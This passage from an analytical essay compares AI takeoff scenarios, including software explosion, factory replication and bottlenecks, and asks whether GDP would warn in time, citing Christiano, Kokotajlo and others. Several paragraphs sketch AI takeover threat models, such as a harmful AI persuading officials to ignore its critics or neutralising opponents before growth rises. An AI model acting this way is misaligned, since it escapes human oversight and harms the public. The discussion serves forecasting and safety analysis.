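The disagreement affects how much warning people would get. Erdil and Barnett expect a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, in which waves of automation disrupt ordinary jobs long before growth or science accelerates dramatically. Voters would then have strong views about AI before the most dangerous period began. If AI automated research first, daily life could still look normal when AI became far more capable than people.

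### Four ways it could go

The table applies Christiano's test to four cases. The times are rough and depend on the estimates discussed earlier.

| Case | What moves first | Warning from GDP | Time to respond | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories replicate, technology stays fixed | Robots, machinery and metals | Several years of very fast growth before output doubles yearly | About six years after full automation | Gradual |
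| Software explosion before robots are ready | AI capability inside a few companies | Little or none | Months to a year or two | No answer until output moves |
| Software explosion and replication together | AI capability, then factories | Late and steep | Months for AI, perhaps a few years for industry | Gradual or fast |
| Bottleneck tasks hold growth back | Work that machines can already do | Modestly faster growth | A decade or more | Gradual, or no one-year doubling |

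If factories replicate with fixed technology, people can see most of what is happening, because the growth requires new mines, power lines and plants. Output grows by an average of 19 percent a year during a four-year doubling, which nobody could overlook. If a government took two years to pass and apply a law, output would rise about 40 percent in that time. Once output doubled every year, it would rise fourfold in two years. The best time to act would therefore be during the first doubling, or earlier, while engineers were still developing robots good enough to do the work.

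80,000 Hours summarises the faster view of takeoff as steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and the slower view as an acceleration spread over 5 to 20 years. A fast software explosion without capable robots would be much harder to see from outside, because most production would still depend on physical work and GDP need not rise much at first. Disembodied AI would eventually run out of useful things to do. Perhaps everyone would have a hundred AI experts checking every small decision, and one more chip would earn less than it cost.

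Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest research systems internally first, which means that only they would have much of the evidence. The most useful signs would be the share of research that AI does and how fast algorithms improve. If progress became ten times faster, AI would advance as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

Governments could not speed up nearly as much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The law also requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead.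 AI advisers could help officials think faster, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

If a software explosion comes before replication, AI could use the interval to design better robots and factories, so the first automated factories might multiply much faster than copies of today's would. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every three months, which is faster than Binder's estimates for existing methods. If the rest of the economy stayed the same size, GDP would grow by 1.5 percent in the first year, 24 percent in the second and about 300 percent in the third. This takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, with about a year of clear warning in the GDP figures.

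AI might not accelerate threats and defences equally. Chan and colleagues note that it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Automated factories could reduce that disadvantage if they were running in time.

If bottleneck tasks hold growth back, governments and workers have the most time to adapt. 80,000 Hours associates slower takeoffs more with a gradual loss of human influence than with a sudden loss of control. But output could still accelerate after years of disappointing figures if a new model or robot could suddenly do the last few tasks. That acceleration would have to wait for new factories unless companies had already built spare capacity.

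### Whether GDP would give a warning in time

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that GDP is the wrong measure to track. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they could require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to occur. He therefore sees no reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

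AI might make a political or military takeover possible before it greatly speeds up economic growth, partly because of cost. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be worth the money as a political faction's strategist. Raising world output also means designing products, building factories and competing with established companies, whereas a takeover might need less time. Governments in a cold war could keep their best AI off the market. An AI system with harmful aims might only have to persuade officials to ignore the researchers who warned about it.

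Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which Christiano's test misleads. In the first, everybody can see AI advancing and small failures give plenty of warning, but companies take years to deploy what they have invented. Growth then goes from 3 to 300 percent a year without stopping at 30. This takeoff counts as fast under the test, although people had time to prepare. In the second, a government uses the country's largest computing centres to build a human-level AI system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as gradual, although the most important events happened quickly.

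He would instead judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He would call it more gradual if smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, AI systems differ from one another, many people are alarmed, several projects are close to the lead, and the world has already become visibly strange. These conditions are a better guide than GDP to people's chances of responding, but he admits they are hard to measure.

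Christiano said he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy each generation and raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This argument is more convincing for software than for robots, which need factories. It also assumes that companies sell their best systems instead of keeping them for research.

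Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. In the forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the two sides disagree about whether growth had become unusual by 1700. Kokotajlo writes that he chose 1700 because the change first became apparent then, and that the outcome was settled by that point. A reply compares this to a case in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and an observer first suspects a new era of growth at the end of the second doubling.

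His argument is strongest for a software explosion, in which persuasion, hacking or strategy could shift power without much new production. It is weaker if a takeover needs large numbers of robots or weapons, because someone has to build the factories first. Those factories would show up in machine tool orders and electricity demand well before they had much effect on GDP.

### How a head start becomes power

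Faster growth makes any head start more valuable. If two countries of equal size grow at the same steady rate and one starts earlier,

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Ratio after a 6-month lead | Ratio after a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about 3 percent a year) | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 4 years | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 16 |
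| 2 months | 8 | 4,096 |

On Binder's path, the fourfold advantage from a two-year lead would take eight years to appear, which would give a rival time to respond. The leading country would have 1.4 times its rival's output after four years and twice as much after six.

Davidson and MacAskill suggest on the Forethought podcast that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The US economy now takes roughly 30 years to double. But a country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many tanks of the same design, a smaller advantage than tanks from 30 years in the future. The comparison works better if the larger economy also does far more research.

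A follower that only matches the leader's growth rate never reduces the ratio between their outputs. To catch up, it would have to grow faster, and even then catching up could take too long. If the leader had four times the follower's output and doubled every year, a follower that grew by 1.2 doublings a year would need ten years to catch up. By then the leader would have grown a thousandfold, probably more than its land and energy supply would allow.

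Physical limits could therefore help the follower. If the leader ran out of good sites for solar panels, its growth would slow while the follower's industry kept doubling, and a follower with similar territory could catch up about two years later. This would require the leader to stay within its borders and leave the follower's factories alone, even while it had several times the follower's industrial strength.

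A follower could also start with more of the right industries. If output doubles every year, starting with twice as much machinery, metal and power production makes up for starting a year late. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build factories. China's large steel industry and high investment make this a real possibility, but China would first need access to AI and robots good enough to do the work.

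Copying is easier in software, because a stolen model or a leaked method can spare a rival years of research. Without copying, an accelerating software explosion would turn even a short lead into a large one. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last, as estimated earlier, a company with a six-month lead would be 2.6 times as efficient as its rival when the rival started, and 11 times as efficient nine months later.

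Chan and colleagues expect the spread of technology to preserve some balance, and new capabilities could improve stability where they favour defence. But they warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. Rivals that foresaw this would have a reason to threaten or attack the leader before the gap grew too large.
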